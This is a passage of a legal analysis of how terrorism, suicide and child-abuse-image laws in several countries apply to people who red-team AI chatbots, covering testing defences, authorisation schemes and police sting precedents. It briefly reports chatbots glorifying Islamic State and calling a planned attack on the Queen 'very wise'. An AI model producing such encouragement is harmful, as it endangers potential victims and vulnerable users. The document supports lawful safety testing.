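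In January 2024, Hall described in the *Daily Telegraph* how he had tried some chatbots while posing as an ordinary member of the public. One "did not stint in its glorification of the Islamic State", according to Sims in *Radicalisation threat posed by AI chatbots must be countered*. The Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots* quotes Hall on why this was not a crime: "Only human beings can commit terrorism offences". One lawyer's informal trial can't establish how often chatbots behaved this way, but it shows that the official who reviewed the UK's terrorism laws thought he could run such a test and write about it in a national newspaper.

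Hall (2025) set out the legal reasoning in a long annex to his annual report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*. He calls a private conversation between one person and a chatbot a "closed loop". Nothing the person types amounts to a propaganda offence, because it is not a crime to encourage a chatbot to commit terrorism and no other human receives the reply. This gap worried him. Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle intending to kill the late Queen, had told a chatbot companion of his purpose, and it had replied that this was "very wise". Hall knew of no other case anywhere in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed an attack plan with a user. The gap is useful to testers because they can lawfully reproduce almost exactly the kind of conversation that worries the authorities.

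The closed loop does not protect a tester who ends up with attack instructions. Hall thinks section 58 applies to practical information obtained from a generative model as it does to a downloaded manual. He also thinks it could apply to the model itself, if someone has specially adapted it to give attack-planning information. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that a person possessed a model they only used online. Possession would be easier to prove against a researcher who retrains an open-weight model on their own computer to see how easily it learns to give such advice, because the whole model is stored there.

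The position is less clear when a chatbot replies in public, for example on a social network. Hall doubts that prosecutors could convict the person who prompted it under sections 1 or 2, because they would have to prove that the person could predict the output. This helps a tester who is trying a prompt for the first time, but one who has already obtained the same answer in private and then repeats the prompt in public would find it much harder to claim that the output was unexpected.

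Hall's views do not bind a court, and the law may change. He considered a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or accessing generative AI intending it to produce statements that encourage terrorism. He rejected this as too broad, partly because it would catch someone experimenting with a chatbot for satire. It would also have caught red-teamers, who try to obtain such statements. He recommended instead that the government consider an offence aimed at programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred. In December 2025 the Home Secretary agreed, in *Response to the 2023 annual report* (Mahmood, 2025), to include the recommendation in the government's wider plans for AI legislation.

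Section 1 is also under review. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Terms of Reference* (2026) cover how the offence "can and should operate in the online environment". Rupert Jones succeeded Hall as Independent Reviewer in November 2026 (*Welcome to the Independent Reviewer's website*).

Prosecutors regularly use these offences. Terrorism prosecutions in 2024 were at one of the highest levels on record, most of them for offences involving documents or banned organisations, and conviction rates were consistently high (Hall, 2026, *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*).

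### Terrorist material in other countries

American federal law has no general equivalent of section 58. A person may read and keep a bomb-making manual, and a tester may obtain one from a chatbot, unless another law protects that information. The nearest offence, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), punishes teaching or distributing information about making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction. The person must either intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or give it to a particular person knowing that the recipient plans to use it that way. A tester who receives instructions and stores them securely has not distributed anything and has no such intention.

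A second law, 18 U.S.C. 2339B, prohibits knowingly giving "material support or resources", including training and expert advice, to a foreign organisation that the US government has designated as terrorist. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld the law even against people who wanted to teach two designated groups how to pursue their aims peacefully, so good intentions are not a defence. But the Court stressed that the law covers only support given to a group or in coordination with it, not independent speech. A red-teamer who generates propaganda in a designated group's style gives the group no support, but one who tested a chatbot the group was building and reported the faults back to it would be at serious risk of prosecution.

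The First Amendment protects most of what remains. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the state can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Instructions for committing crimes get less protection when the speaker wants people to follow them. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had accepted, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book.

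EU Regulation 2021/784 requires hosting services to remove terrorist content within an hour of receiving an order from a national authority. Material disseminated to the public for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to prevent or counter terrorism, does not count as terrorist content, but the authority has to assess whether that is its true purpose. This exclusion can help a researcher keep a published example online, but it does not protect the researcher from prosecution, because each member state has its own terrorism offences.

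Those offences differ by country. France made it a crime in 2016 to habitually visit terrorist websites, but its Constitutional Council struck down the offence in February 2017 and a revised version that December. Australia has moved closer to the British approach. Since January 2024, accessing or possessing "violent extremist material" online has been a federal crime there, with defences for journalism and for research that is necessary and reasonable in the circumstances.

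### Encouraging suicide and self-harm

Under section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961, a person in England and Wales commits an offence by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting another person's suicide, if they intend to encourage or assist it. The offence applies even if nobody attempts suicide and the offender has no particular victim in mind. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

Section 184 of the Online Safety Act 2023 created a similar offence for serious self-harm, meaning injury as grave as grievous bodily harm. It covers messages, publications and showing or giving material to someone. The offence requires intent and carries up to five years in prison. The Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in 2025, contained a wider replacement that would still require intent but would also cover physical help, such as handing someone a blade.

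Journalists and campaign groups have posed as suicidal teenagers to find out what chatbots would say to them. A tester who does this is not encouraging another person, since the only other party to the conversation is a machine. If the chatbot replies with encouragement, it reaches only the tester, who does not want anyone to act on it. Showing the transcript to a colleague involves a second person, but the tester still does not intend to encourage suicide.

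*Minnesota v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) concerned the kind of conduct these laws target. William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse, pretended online to be a suicidal young woman, befriended people who were thinking of killing themselves and urged them to do it. A court convicted him over the deaths of a man in England and a student in Canada. Minnesota's statute punished anyone who intentionally "advises, encourages, or assists" a suicide. The state's supreme court struck out "advises" and "encourages" because they covered too much speech that the First Amendment protects, including general discussion of suicide. It kept "assists", which can still cover speech that is aimed at a particular person and gives that person what they need to carry out the suicide. The case went back to the trial court, which convicted him of assisting the man's suicide and attempting to assist the student's. In December 2015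 the state's court of appeals upheld the first conviction and reversed the second.

Australia's law applies earlier, when someone obtains the material. Section 474.29A of its Criminal Code covers using a carriage service, which includes the internet, to access, send or publish material that incites suicide or teaches a method. Section 474.29B covers possessing or producing such material for that use. These acts closely match what happens in a chatbot test, but the offences also require the person to intend that they or someone else will use the material to incite suicide, to promote or teach a method, or to commit suicide. A tester in Sydney is therefore in much the same position as one in London. The penalty is a fine, not prison.

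### When a private test becomes public

Publishing test results gives the outputs an audience. This matters most for terrorist propaganda in the UK, where recklessness is enough for the offence of encouraging terrorism. A researcher who posts a persuasive AI-written call to attack synagogues, with no comment, may be aware of the risk that some readers will take it as encouragement. The 2006 Act gives a defence to a person who did not intend to encourage terrorism, if the material neither expressed their views nor had their endorsement and this was clear in all the circumstances. Short extracts quoted critically in a paper should meet that condition, but the same extracts posted as screenshots without comment might not.

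The defence does not cover instructions. A tester who publishes a working attack plan could commit the section 2 offence by being reckless about whether it will help a terrorist, even if the paper condemns terrorism. Readers who download the plan may also have to justify having it under section 58. There is little scientific reason to take either risk, since a paper can report that a model gave usable instructions without printing them.

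A method for getting past a model's safeguards is harder to judge. Hall points out that section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it a crime to do something capable of encouraging or assisting an offence, if the person believes that someone will commit the offence and that the act will help. Parliament excluded the propaganda offences in the 2006 Act from this rule but did not exclude section 58. His example is someone who creates a model designed to produce bomb-making manuals. By the same reasoning, a researcher could be at risk for publishing a working method for extracting attack instructions if they believe readers will use it for that. Acting reasonably is a defence under the 2007 Act, but Hall finds it hard to predict how the defence would apply to AI, and notes that prosecutors rarely use the Act.

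Publishing a chatbot's encouragement to self-harm is legally safer, because the British offences require intent, not just recklessness. English law allows a jury to infer intent when a person knew that a result was virtually certain, which might matter if someone posted a detailed method in a forum for people in crisis. Even when the publisher is far from certain of the result, the material could injure a reader without the publisher committing a crime.

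| Content | Act punished | Does purpose matter? | Main risk to a tester |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack instructions (UK, Terrorism Act 2000, section 58) | Collecting, recording, possessing or viewing online | Only through the reasonable-excuse defence | Arrest over saved test logs |
| Terrorist propaganda (UK, Terrorism Act 2006, sections 1 and 2) | Publishing or distributing | Yes: intent or recklessness | Publishing outputs without clearly rejecting them |
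| Explosives and weapons information (US, 18 U.S.C. 842(p)) | Teaching or distributing | Yes: intent, or knowledge of the recipient's plans | Passing instructions to someone known to be planning violence |
| Support for designated groups (US, 18 U.S.C. 2339B) | Providing support, including expert advice | No, but the person must know what the group is | Working with the group or for it |
| Terrorist content online (EU Regulation 2021/784) | Failing to remove it after an order (hosting services only) | Yes: research and journalism are excluded | Removal of published examples |
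| Encouragement to suicide (England and Wales, Suicide Act 1961, section 2) | Encouraging or assisting another person | Yes: intent | Very low in private; higher if a method reaches people in crisis |
| Encouragement to serious self-harm (UK, Online Safety Act 2023, section 184) | Communicating, publishing or showing | Yes: intent | As for suicide |
| Assisting suicide (Minnesota) | Giving a particular person what they need | Yes: intent | Very low unless a real person at risk is involved |
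| Suicide material (Australia, Criminal Code, sections 474.29A and 474.29B) | Accessing, sending, publishing or possessing | Yes: intended use | Having to show why the material was obtained |

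## Getting official authority to test

A tester who keeps terrorist propaganda or self-harm content private seldom needs permission, but generating CSAM requires it. Sections 111 and 112 of the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 let ministers create a technology testing defence, under which an authorised person who produces illegal sexual material in a test is not guilty of an offence. Ministers have had this power since 29 June 2026, but Mai and colleagues, three of whom work at the government's AI Security Institute, wrote after that date that the defence was "not yet operational".

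### What ministers can do

Section 111 protects nobody until a secretary of state (a senior minister) has made regulations that set out the defence and then authorised the people who may use it. Under section 252 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft. The minister must also consult the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice about anything their own legislatures could have enacted.

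Parliament does not vote on individual authorisations. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, which the Home Office wrote in November 2025 to justify the new powers, calls the choice of testers and conditions "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". The Home Office argued that the testers would change over time, and that a slow procedure could leave periods when nobody was able to test.

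The defence can cover anything a person does "in the course of, or in connection with" testing technology for one of two purposes. One is to investigate whether somebody may have made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material, for example when a charity examines a modified model from an offenders' forum. The other is to find out whether the technology can be used to create such material, for example when red-teamers test a general-purpose image generator. The words "in connection with" are useful to testers because a test involves more than typing prompts, and several of the acts involved can be offences in their own right. The server stores the output, a colleague may open it to check what it shows, and somebody has to delete it.

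Both purposes concern what a technology can create, so it is unclear whether they cover some safety work. A company might want to generate new images to test whether its CSAM detector recognises them. The detector doesn't create anything, so a test of the detector alone seems to fall outside section 111. A developer that wanted to train a filter on the illegal output of an authorised test would have to argue that the training was connected with the test.

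An authorisation can carry conditions, which the minister may write into the regulations or set case by case. The regulations can also let the minister change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. They can require testers to pay fees, but only to cover the cost of running the scheme, including checking that testers comply. The Act does not exempt charities or universities from paying.

A tester who breaks a condition could face a new criminal offence, punishable by a fine at most. The Home Office said it was exploring alternatives, but might need the offence for authorised testers who substantially ignored the safety conditions. Section 111 does not settle whether such a tester would also lose the defence. If so, an authorised tester who saved an image to the wrong server could face up to 10 years in prison for making the image, rather than just a fine. The regulations will need to settle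 this, and also whether the defendant has to prove the defence or the prosecution has to disprove it.

The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) says ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The Home Office memorandum adds that ministers could authorise their own officials. Neither document mentions academics or journalists. Section 111 does not exclude them, but it gives nobody a right to an authorisation. The government also promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards that protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support researchers' wellbeing.

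### Which offences the defence can cover

The defence can apply only to offences listed in section 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The list for England and Wales covers most of what could go wrong in a test for illegal sexual content:

| Listed offence | How a test might commit it |
| --- | --- |
| Protection of Children Act 1978, section 1(1)(a) to (c) | Generating a realistic indecent image of a child, or sending it to a colleague |
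| Criminal Justice Act 1988, section 160(1) | Keeping that image |
| Coroners and Justice Act 2009, section 62 | Keeping a cartoon or drawing that counts as a prohibited image |
| Serious Crime Act 2015, section 69 | Saving a chatbot's advice on how to abuse a child |
| Sexual Offences Act 2003, section 46A | Downloading a model that an offender adapted to make abuse images |
| Sexual Offences Act 2003, sections 66B(1), 66E(1) and 66F(1) and (2) | Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, requesting one, or sharing the result |
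| Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, sections 63 and 67A | Keeping extreme pornography, or pornography that shows strangulation or suffocation |
| Obscene Publications Act 1959, section 2 | Publishing obscene output, including text |
| Communications Act 2003, section 127(1) | Sending indecent output over a public network |

The original bill contained a narrower power aimed at testing for CSAM. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who took the bill through the House of Lords, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) that the government had widened the power to cover extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and advice on grooming children. Testers need the NCII part least, since they can usually test with a photograph of a consenting colleague.

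The list contains no terrorism, suicide or self-harm offence. This makes little difference for suicide and self-harm, because those offences require an intention that a tester does not have. It matters more for attack instructions, because a company's red-teamers often test for many kinds of dangerous output in one exercise. An authorisation would protect them while they tried to elicit CSAM but not while they tried to elicit a bomb-making guide, for which they would still have to rely on the reasonable-excuse defence in section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000.

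Another omission looks accidental. Mai and colleagues report that the 2026 Act also adds an offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, section 66I, covering tools that generate fake intimate images of adults. Section 112 lists the equivalent offence for child abuse images but not this one. A researcher who adapted a model into a "nudify" tool to study it could be authorised to make the images but have no testing defence for making the tool. The gap is wider in Northern Ireland's part of the list, which includes no offence specific to intimate images.

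Ministers can fill these gaps by regulations, again with the approval of both Houses. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power because it lets ministers amend an Act of Parliament without a new Act. The Home Office said it wanted the power so that the list could keep up with changes to the law on prohibited images, including changes that Parliament forgot to add to it. Adding section 66I would fit that purpose well. The wording is broad enough for ministers to add section 58 of the Terrorism Act too, but peers could fairly object that the government had asked for the power for a different purpose.

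### Testing before the regulations arrive

Section 111 does not protect an organisation that starts testing before ministers authorise it, even if it expects authorisation later. Section 250 of the 2026 Act, which came into force on the same day as the testing power, now also makes an organisation guilty of an offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. If a company's head of safety personally runs an unauthorised test and generates CSAM, prosecutors could charge the company as well. Section 250 excludes conduct wholly abroad unless the company would have been guilty had it done the same thing itself.

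Ministers could bring the Act's image-generator offence into force before the testing regulations. A researcher who already holds an offender's modified model would then have to delete it or rely on the offence's defence for preventing or investigating crime.

### The argument over compulsory testing

The government argues that the defence is needed because people cannot fix weaknesses they are not allowed to look for. Hanson wrote that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested for this material, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked. He gave peers the same explanation when he introduced the new clauses on 27 November 2025. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, which reproduces the official record, he promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" and said that the defence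 would help developers design out harmful outputs.

The announcement's headline said that reports had more than doubled. According to the accompanying figures, the Internet Watch Foundation acted on 426 reports of AI-generated CSAM between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. Each report is a web page, which may hold one image or hundreds. The number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, while those in the most severe legal category rose from 2,621 to 3,086. The figures support the claim that the material is getting worse, but they don't show how much of it came from mainstream models whose makers would have caught the problem by testing.

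Child safety campaigners welcomed the defence but objected that companies could ignore it. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC told the BBC that "this cannot be optional" and called for a mandatory duty on developers (*UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*). Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on children's safety online, led the attempt in the Lords to create such a duty. Her first version, Amendment 266, would have made online services, including generative AI services, assess how likely it was that people could use them to create child abuse images (Parallel Parliament, *All 9 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026).

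A provider that found a risk would have had to agree a plan to reduce it. Providers already regulated under the Online Safety Act 2023 would have dealt with Ofcom, and the rest with the National Crime Agency. An unregulated provider that refused could have received a penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Hanson replied that the plan would put "unmanageable and unnecessary operational burdens" on the agency and Ofcom. Kidron answered that officials had used the same argument for years against the image-generator offence, which the government was now creating.

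Kidron tried again on 2 March 2026 with Amendment 209. Its text, published by UK Parliament, gave regulated providers two working days to report a risk to Ofcom, and Kidron said they would have 14 days to mitigate it. "But this new measure is permission, not obligation—and permission is not enough," she told the Lords, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Lord Pannick, a barrister, added that a legal duty to assess the risk would help parents who sued a provider for damages.

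Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservative opposition, supported the aim but doubted that companies would assess themselves properly. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records him asking what standard an assessment would have to meet, and what would happen if a company did it superficially. Kidron answered that Parliament could pass the duty and leave Ofcom and the government to write the guidance, as it usually does. This reasonably answers the question of standards, but the amendment did not require anyone outside the company to check the assessment.

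Hanson replied that the testing defence would already help companies to assess their risks. He also said that the government had tabled its own amendment that day to let it bring more AI services under the Online Safety Act. A separate duty, he argued, would duplicate that law and cause legal uncertainty. Kidron said that officials had told her the government's policy covered only chatbots, not generative models in general. She forced a vote and lost by 145 to 121, as UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records. Nearly all the votes against came from Labour peers, and most Conservatives did not vote.

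Although campaigners spoke of making testing compulsory, Kidron's amendment required only a risk assessment. A company could have written one without generating any images, by examining its training data and how similar models had failed. The duty would therefore not have forced companies to commit offences before the defence was ready. It would also have let a reluctant company skip testing, which provides the most informative evidence.

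On 18 March peers approved the government's alternative by 83 votes to 64, according to UK Parliament. It became section 248 of the Act, which lets ministers apply Online Safety Act duties to AI services, including the duty to assess the risk of illegal content. Its wording covers more than Kidron feared it would, because it defines an "AI service" as any internet service that can generate AI content. It may still not cover models that people download and run on their own computers, which was one of her main concerns. Like section 111, it changes nothing until ministers make regulations. They must report their progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless they have published draft regulations by then.

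### "Legitimate reason" in England

For now, a tester in England has to rely on defences that Parliament wrote for people who already hold illegal images. A person charged with possessing an indecent photograph of a child under section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 can avoid conviction by proving a "legitimate reason" for having it. The offences of possessing prohibited images and paedophile manuals have similar defences.

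The leading case is *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000). A lecturer at the University of Bristol had indecent photographs of children on a computer and said he had been doing academic research. The High Court held that research can be a legitimate reason for possessing such material, depending on the facts of the case. A court must decide whether the defendant is a genuine researcher with "no alternative" to possessing the material, or a person with an unhealthy interest who is pretending to do research. The judges added that courts should be sceptical and not accept the defence too readily.

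An AI safety team with a written plan, its employer's approval and secure storage would look very different from a lecturer with a private collection. The team could still find it difficult to show that it had "no alternative", because a prosecutor would ask why it could not have tested the safeguards with lawful material, or stopped at the first failure.

*Atkins* is also one of the rulings that treat deliberately saving an image as making one. The legitimate-reason defence applies to possession but not to the more serious charge of making, however good a tester's reason.

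In 2003, Parliament added a defence to the offence of making indecent images of children, which is now section 1B of the Protection of Children Act 1978. The defendant must prove that making the image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. Police analysts and Internet Watch Foundation staff need this protection because they copy images at work. A developer could argue that finding flaws in a model prevents crime, but it would have to make that argument as the defendant in a criminal trial.

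The Online Safety Act extended the defence to Ofcom's staff, and to people who assist Ofcom, when they make an image for its online safety functions. An outside specialist whom Ofcom engages to test a service may therefore have a defence now, without waiting for section 111, but could not use it for independent research.

### Research defences in other countries

Canada's defence covers more acts than England's. Section 163.1(6) of its Criminal Code applies to making, distributing and accessing CSAM as well as possessing it. The act must have a legitimate purpose related to the administration of justice, science, medicine, education or art, and must not pose an undue risk of harm to people under 18. In *R v Katigbak* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the case of a man who said he had collected hundreds of images for an art exhibition about child exploitation. It held that a defendant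 must genuinely have had one of the listed purposes, and that the act must be objectively connected to that purpose. Once there is evidence for the defence, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

A red-teamer in Toronto who generates images of invented children, keeps them secure and deletes them promptly has a good argument on both parts of the test. An image that resembles a real child would be harder to defend, because a leak could harm that child. A company would also have to show that commercial safety testing counts as science. The weakness of the Canadian approach is that nobody can obtain a ruling before testing.

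Australia offers approval in advance. Under section 474.24 of its federal Criminal Code, a person is not criminally responsible for the main online CSAM offences if the conduct is of public benefit and goes no further than the public benefit requires. Scientific, medical or educational research qualifies only if the minister has approved it in writing. This resembles the British scheme, but it covers research in general, not only tests of what a technology can create, so a study of detection software could qualify. The states have their own offences and defences, which a researcher would need to check separately.

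Section 184b(5) of Germany's Criminal Code exempts acts that serve only to carry out state functions, tasks agreed with a competent public authority, or official or professional duties. The exemption covers obtaining CSAM, possessing it and passing it to another person, but not publishing it or the separate production offences. A charity or university could therefore seek an agreement with a public authority before testing. A developer's employee might claim that red-teaming is a professional duty, but the statute requires the duty to be carried out lawfully, so a company presumably cannot create an exemption just by writing the task into a contract.

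EU law leaves most decisions about authority to test to the member states. Directive 2011/93 requires them to criminalise acts involving CSAM only when a person commits them "without right", and its preamble explains that a state may therefore allow a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes. The directive does not oblige states to provide this defence, so a researcher who is protected in one member state may have no defence in another.

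In February 2024, the European Commission proposed a recast of the directive that would protect organisations that work against child sexual abuse in the public interest, if a national authority has authorised them and they keep to the conditions. The Commission had hotlines in mind, and the activities it listed were receiving and analysing reports, notifying the police, cooperating with hosting companies and searching public material. The list does not include generating new images to test a model, so the proposal would do little for red-teamers unless the final version is broader.

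### The United States

American federal law has no exemption for testing. Mai and colleagues found nothing comparable to the British defence, and no statute lets an official license a company to generate CSAM. A tester has only the narrow defences to possession in sections 2252A and 1466A. Proposals for a federal safe harbour would change this, but companies cannot rely on them unless they become law.

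A British authorisation would not protect a developer from prosecution in the US, because section 111 can provide a defence only to offences under UK law. Suppose an American developer set up a testing team in London and ministers authorised it. If the team's prompts produced illegal images on a server in Virginia, or the team sent the images to engineers in California, American prosecutors could still bring charges. To avoid this, the developer would have to run the model in the UK, keep the output there and send only a written description of the failures to the US.

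Some states have long made exceptions for research. The Ohio law that the Supreme Court considered in *Osborne v. Ohio* exempted material that people such as doctors, scientists and researchers held for a proper purpose. Arkansas appears to have gone further by exempting the testing of AI systems, although Mai and colleagues list no testing exemption in any state. Anyone hoping to use the Arkansas exemption should check its current wording, especially whether it covers outside researchers as well as developers, and making an image as well as possessing one.

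Even a broad state exemption binds only that state's prosecutors. Federal prosecutors could still charge a tester in Arkansas under section 2252A or 1466A. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court confirmed that the state and federal governments may each prosecute a person for the same act, so an acquittal in state court would not prevent a federal trial.

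## What the rules for police sting operations can and cannot teach

Police officers sometimes break the law to catch criminals. They buy drugs, pay bribes and pose as traders in illegal images, and courts rarely object. A tester might fairly ask why similar rules could not cover someone who breaks the law to make an AI system safer.

Police stings raise two separate legal questions: whether the state induced the suspect to commit the crime (entrapment), and whether the state could permit its own agent to do something that would otherwise be a crime (authorised criminality). A red-teamer is in the agent's position, so the rules on authorised criminality are the useful ones.

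### Entrapment protects the suspect

In February 1984 Keith Jacobson, a 56-year-old farmer in Nebraska, ordered two magazines containing photographs of nude boys from a Californian bookshop, which was legal at the time. Congress changed the law within three months, and postal inspectors found his name on the shop's mailing list. Two government agencies then spent more than two years writing to him, posing as five organisations and a pen pal. Some of the letters presented interest in such material as a stand against censorship. Jacobson finally ordered an illegal magazine from one of their catalogues and was arrested after it arrived.

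In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the US Supreme Court overturned Jacobson's conviction by five votes to four. Entrapment is a full defence in American federal courts. If the government induced the crime, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was already disposed to commit it before any agent approached him. Jacobson had received 26 months of mailings before he placed his order, and prosecutors could not show that his willingness came from anything else. The Court thought he would probably have had no defence if agents had simply offered him the magazine and he had promptly bought it.

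Entrapment is not a defence in England, because the defendant did commit the crime and meant to, but a judge can halt the prosecution as an abuse of the court's process. In the leading case, *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords contrasted ordinary test purchases with pressure. Officers may buy a can of lager from a shop that is not licensed to sell cans singly, because any customer might do the same, but they may not pressure a vulnerable addict with larger and larger offers of money until he supplies drugs, and then have him prosecuted.

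The European Court of Human Rights treats police incitement as a breach of the right to a fair trial. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), two plain-clothes officers worked through a suspected small-time dealer to reach a textile worker with no criminal record and asked him for 20 grams of heroin. He had none at home and got it from someone else. A Portuguese court sentenced him to six years in prison. The European Court found that the officers had instigated the offence. They had no good reason to suspect him, and no judge had ordered or supervised the operation.

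These rulings stop the state from punishing a person for a crime the state created. Nobody can prosecute a model, so a tester cannot entrap one. Red-teamers use the tactics the Lords condemned. They deceive the model, badger it and reword their requests, because hostile users will do the same.

Entrapment could still matter if the state tested a product and then prosecuted its maker. An official who typed a request that an ordinary user might make would be doing something close to a test purchase. The company would have a better complaint if officials spent weeks devising an attack and then charged the company over the one illegal picture that resulted.

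These rules apply even less directly to private testers. In *R v TL* (2018), a man from a group called Predator Hunters had posed online as a 14-year-old girl, and someone using the defendant's phone had arranged to meet "her" for sex. The trial judge stopped the case because he thought the group had entrapped the defendant. The Court of Appeal reversed him because the entrapment doctrine exists to restrain the misuse of state power. A private citizen's misconduct could end a prosecution only if it were so gross that relying on the evidence would compromise the court's integrity. The judges knew of no reported case where this had happened.

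They also noted that the man from Predator Hunters had committed no offence himself. His position differs from that of a tester who generates CSAM, which is itself an offence. The judgment quotes Lord Hoffmann in *Looseley*, who said that a test purchaser who asks for drugs is technically acting unlawfully and has no statutory defence, although English courts do not treat this as an abuse of power. A sting can therefore be fair to the suspect even when the officer has broken the law, and whether the officer had permission is a separate question.

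### Who can authorise a crime

The Federal Bureau of Investigation's (FBI) internal rules for sting operations are *The Attorney General's Guidelines on Federal Bureau of Investigation Undercover Operations*, which John Ashcroft signed as attorney general. The US Department of Justice's *Frequently Requested Records* page dates them to 30 May 2002. The guidelines let an undercover employee do something that would be a crime for a private person for only three reasons: to obtain necessary evidence that is not reasonably available otherwise, to keep up a cover identity, or to prevent death or serious injury. They forbid violence except in self-defence.

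More serious crimes need more senior approval. The head of a field office can approve minor offences and some listed acts, such as buying stolen goods. Most felonies need approval from headquarters, where a committee of FBI staff and Justice Department lawyers reviews the plan before an assistant director decides. If there is a significant risk of violence, the director or another very senior official decides.

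For sensitive operations, a federal prosecutor must also supply a letter of support, which should include a finding that the potential benefits outweigh the harm. The department's Inspector General, in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance*, calls this a cost-benefit analysis. Approval lasts at most six months, after which the FBI needs a new one. The committee keeps a file of every application and reports annually to the attorney general. Nobody can enforce the guidelines in court, so a breach gives a defendant no rights.

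In Britain, the *Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021* lets designated officials authorise an undercover officer or informant to commit specified crimes. As passed, the Act gave this power to police forces, the intelligence services and regulators such as the Food Standards Agency and the Gambling Commission, but not to Ofcom.

The 2021 Act set out the test in a new section 29B of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*. The official must believe that the crime is proportionate and that it is necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting crime or disorder, or for the country's economic well-being. They must also consider whether lawful conduct could reasonably achieve the same result. Mountford Chambers, a group of barristers, points out that the section does not say the official must "reasonably" believe these things, so it does not expressly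 require good grounds for the belief.

An authorisation for an adult normally lasts 12 months and covers only the source, conduct and investigation it describes. No judge has to approve it first, but the official must notify a Judicial Commissioner within seven days of granting it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner reviews how public bodies use the power and reports on it. Victims of an authorised crime can still claim criminal injuries compensation.

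Even the police would struggle to use this power to red-team a chatbot. The 2000 Act defines a source as someone who establishes or maintains a relationship with another person for a covert purpose, and a chatbot is not a person. The power could cover an informant who joins a forum where offenders trade modified models, but it would not naturally cover a specialist who tests one of those models at the police station.

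Australia calls its system "controlled operations", and Part IAB of the *Crimes Act 1914* protects participants from criminal and civil liability. Law enforcement agencies authorise their own operations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Controlled Operations Annual Report 2018–19* covers three of these agencies, including the Australian Federal Police. The authorising officer must have reasonable grounds to believe that a serious offence has taken place or is likely to, and that it is serious enough to justify the operation. The unlawful conduct must go no further than an effective operation requires, and cannot include a sexual offence against any person.

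To run an operation for more than three months, an agency must get an extension from a tribunal member outside the agency. Agencies keep a register of operations and report every six months to the Ombudsman, who inspects their records. The Act also protects some civilians who follow an officer's instructions. An agency could in principle bring an outside AI specialist into an investigation of an offender's model. Routine testing of a commercial product would not qualify, because there would be no suspected offence to investigate.

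### Germany's rule on synthetic images

Some closed abuse forums admit newcomers only if they upload abuse images, on the assumption that an undercover officer could not lawfully do so. Germans call this a *Keuschheitsprobe*, or chastity test. In March 2020 Germany changed section 184b of its Criminal Code so that investigators could pass the test with synthetic images. The exemption covers both sharing such an image and making one in order to share it.

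The image must not record a real event or be made using a picture of a child or young person. Under the committee text in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, investigating by other means must also be hopeless or considerably more difficult. Section 110d of the Code of Criminal Procedure requires a court to consent in writing and for a limited period. The application must show that the officers have been thoroughly prepared. In an emergency a prosecutor can consent instead, but the police must stop unless a court agrees within three working days. Parliament later created a similar exemption for texts that instruct readers how to abuse children (Bundestag, 2021).

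This exemption is the closest precedent for generating CSAM lawfully. A legislature accepted that making an illegal image can be justified if the image is synthetic, the need is real and a judge approves. Developers cannot use the exemption because it applies only to official acts in a criminal investigation.

Red-teaming could do less harm than the police operations the German rule allows. The police give their images to offenders, who may keep and trade them, whereas testers need not show the output to anyone outside their team. But the police have more control over the content. They can discard any images that resemble a real child before using one, while a tester's model may produce such an image before anyone can check it.

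The ban on using pictures of children would also cause trouble for testers. Commercial image models are trained on enormous collections of photographs, which usually include children, and it is unclear from the ban's wording whether everything such a model generates has been made "using" those photographs.

### When the police ran the sites

Playpen was a dark web site for sharing CSAM, with more than 150,000 users by the FBI's count. The FBI seized its server in February 2015 and kept the site running for 13 days from a government building in Virginia. Under a warrant, agents used a hacking tool to identify visitors who had hidden their locations. By May 2017 the FBI had counted at least 350 arrests in the United States and 548 abroad. It said the investigation had identified or rescued 55 abused children in the United States and 296 elsewhere.

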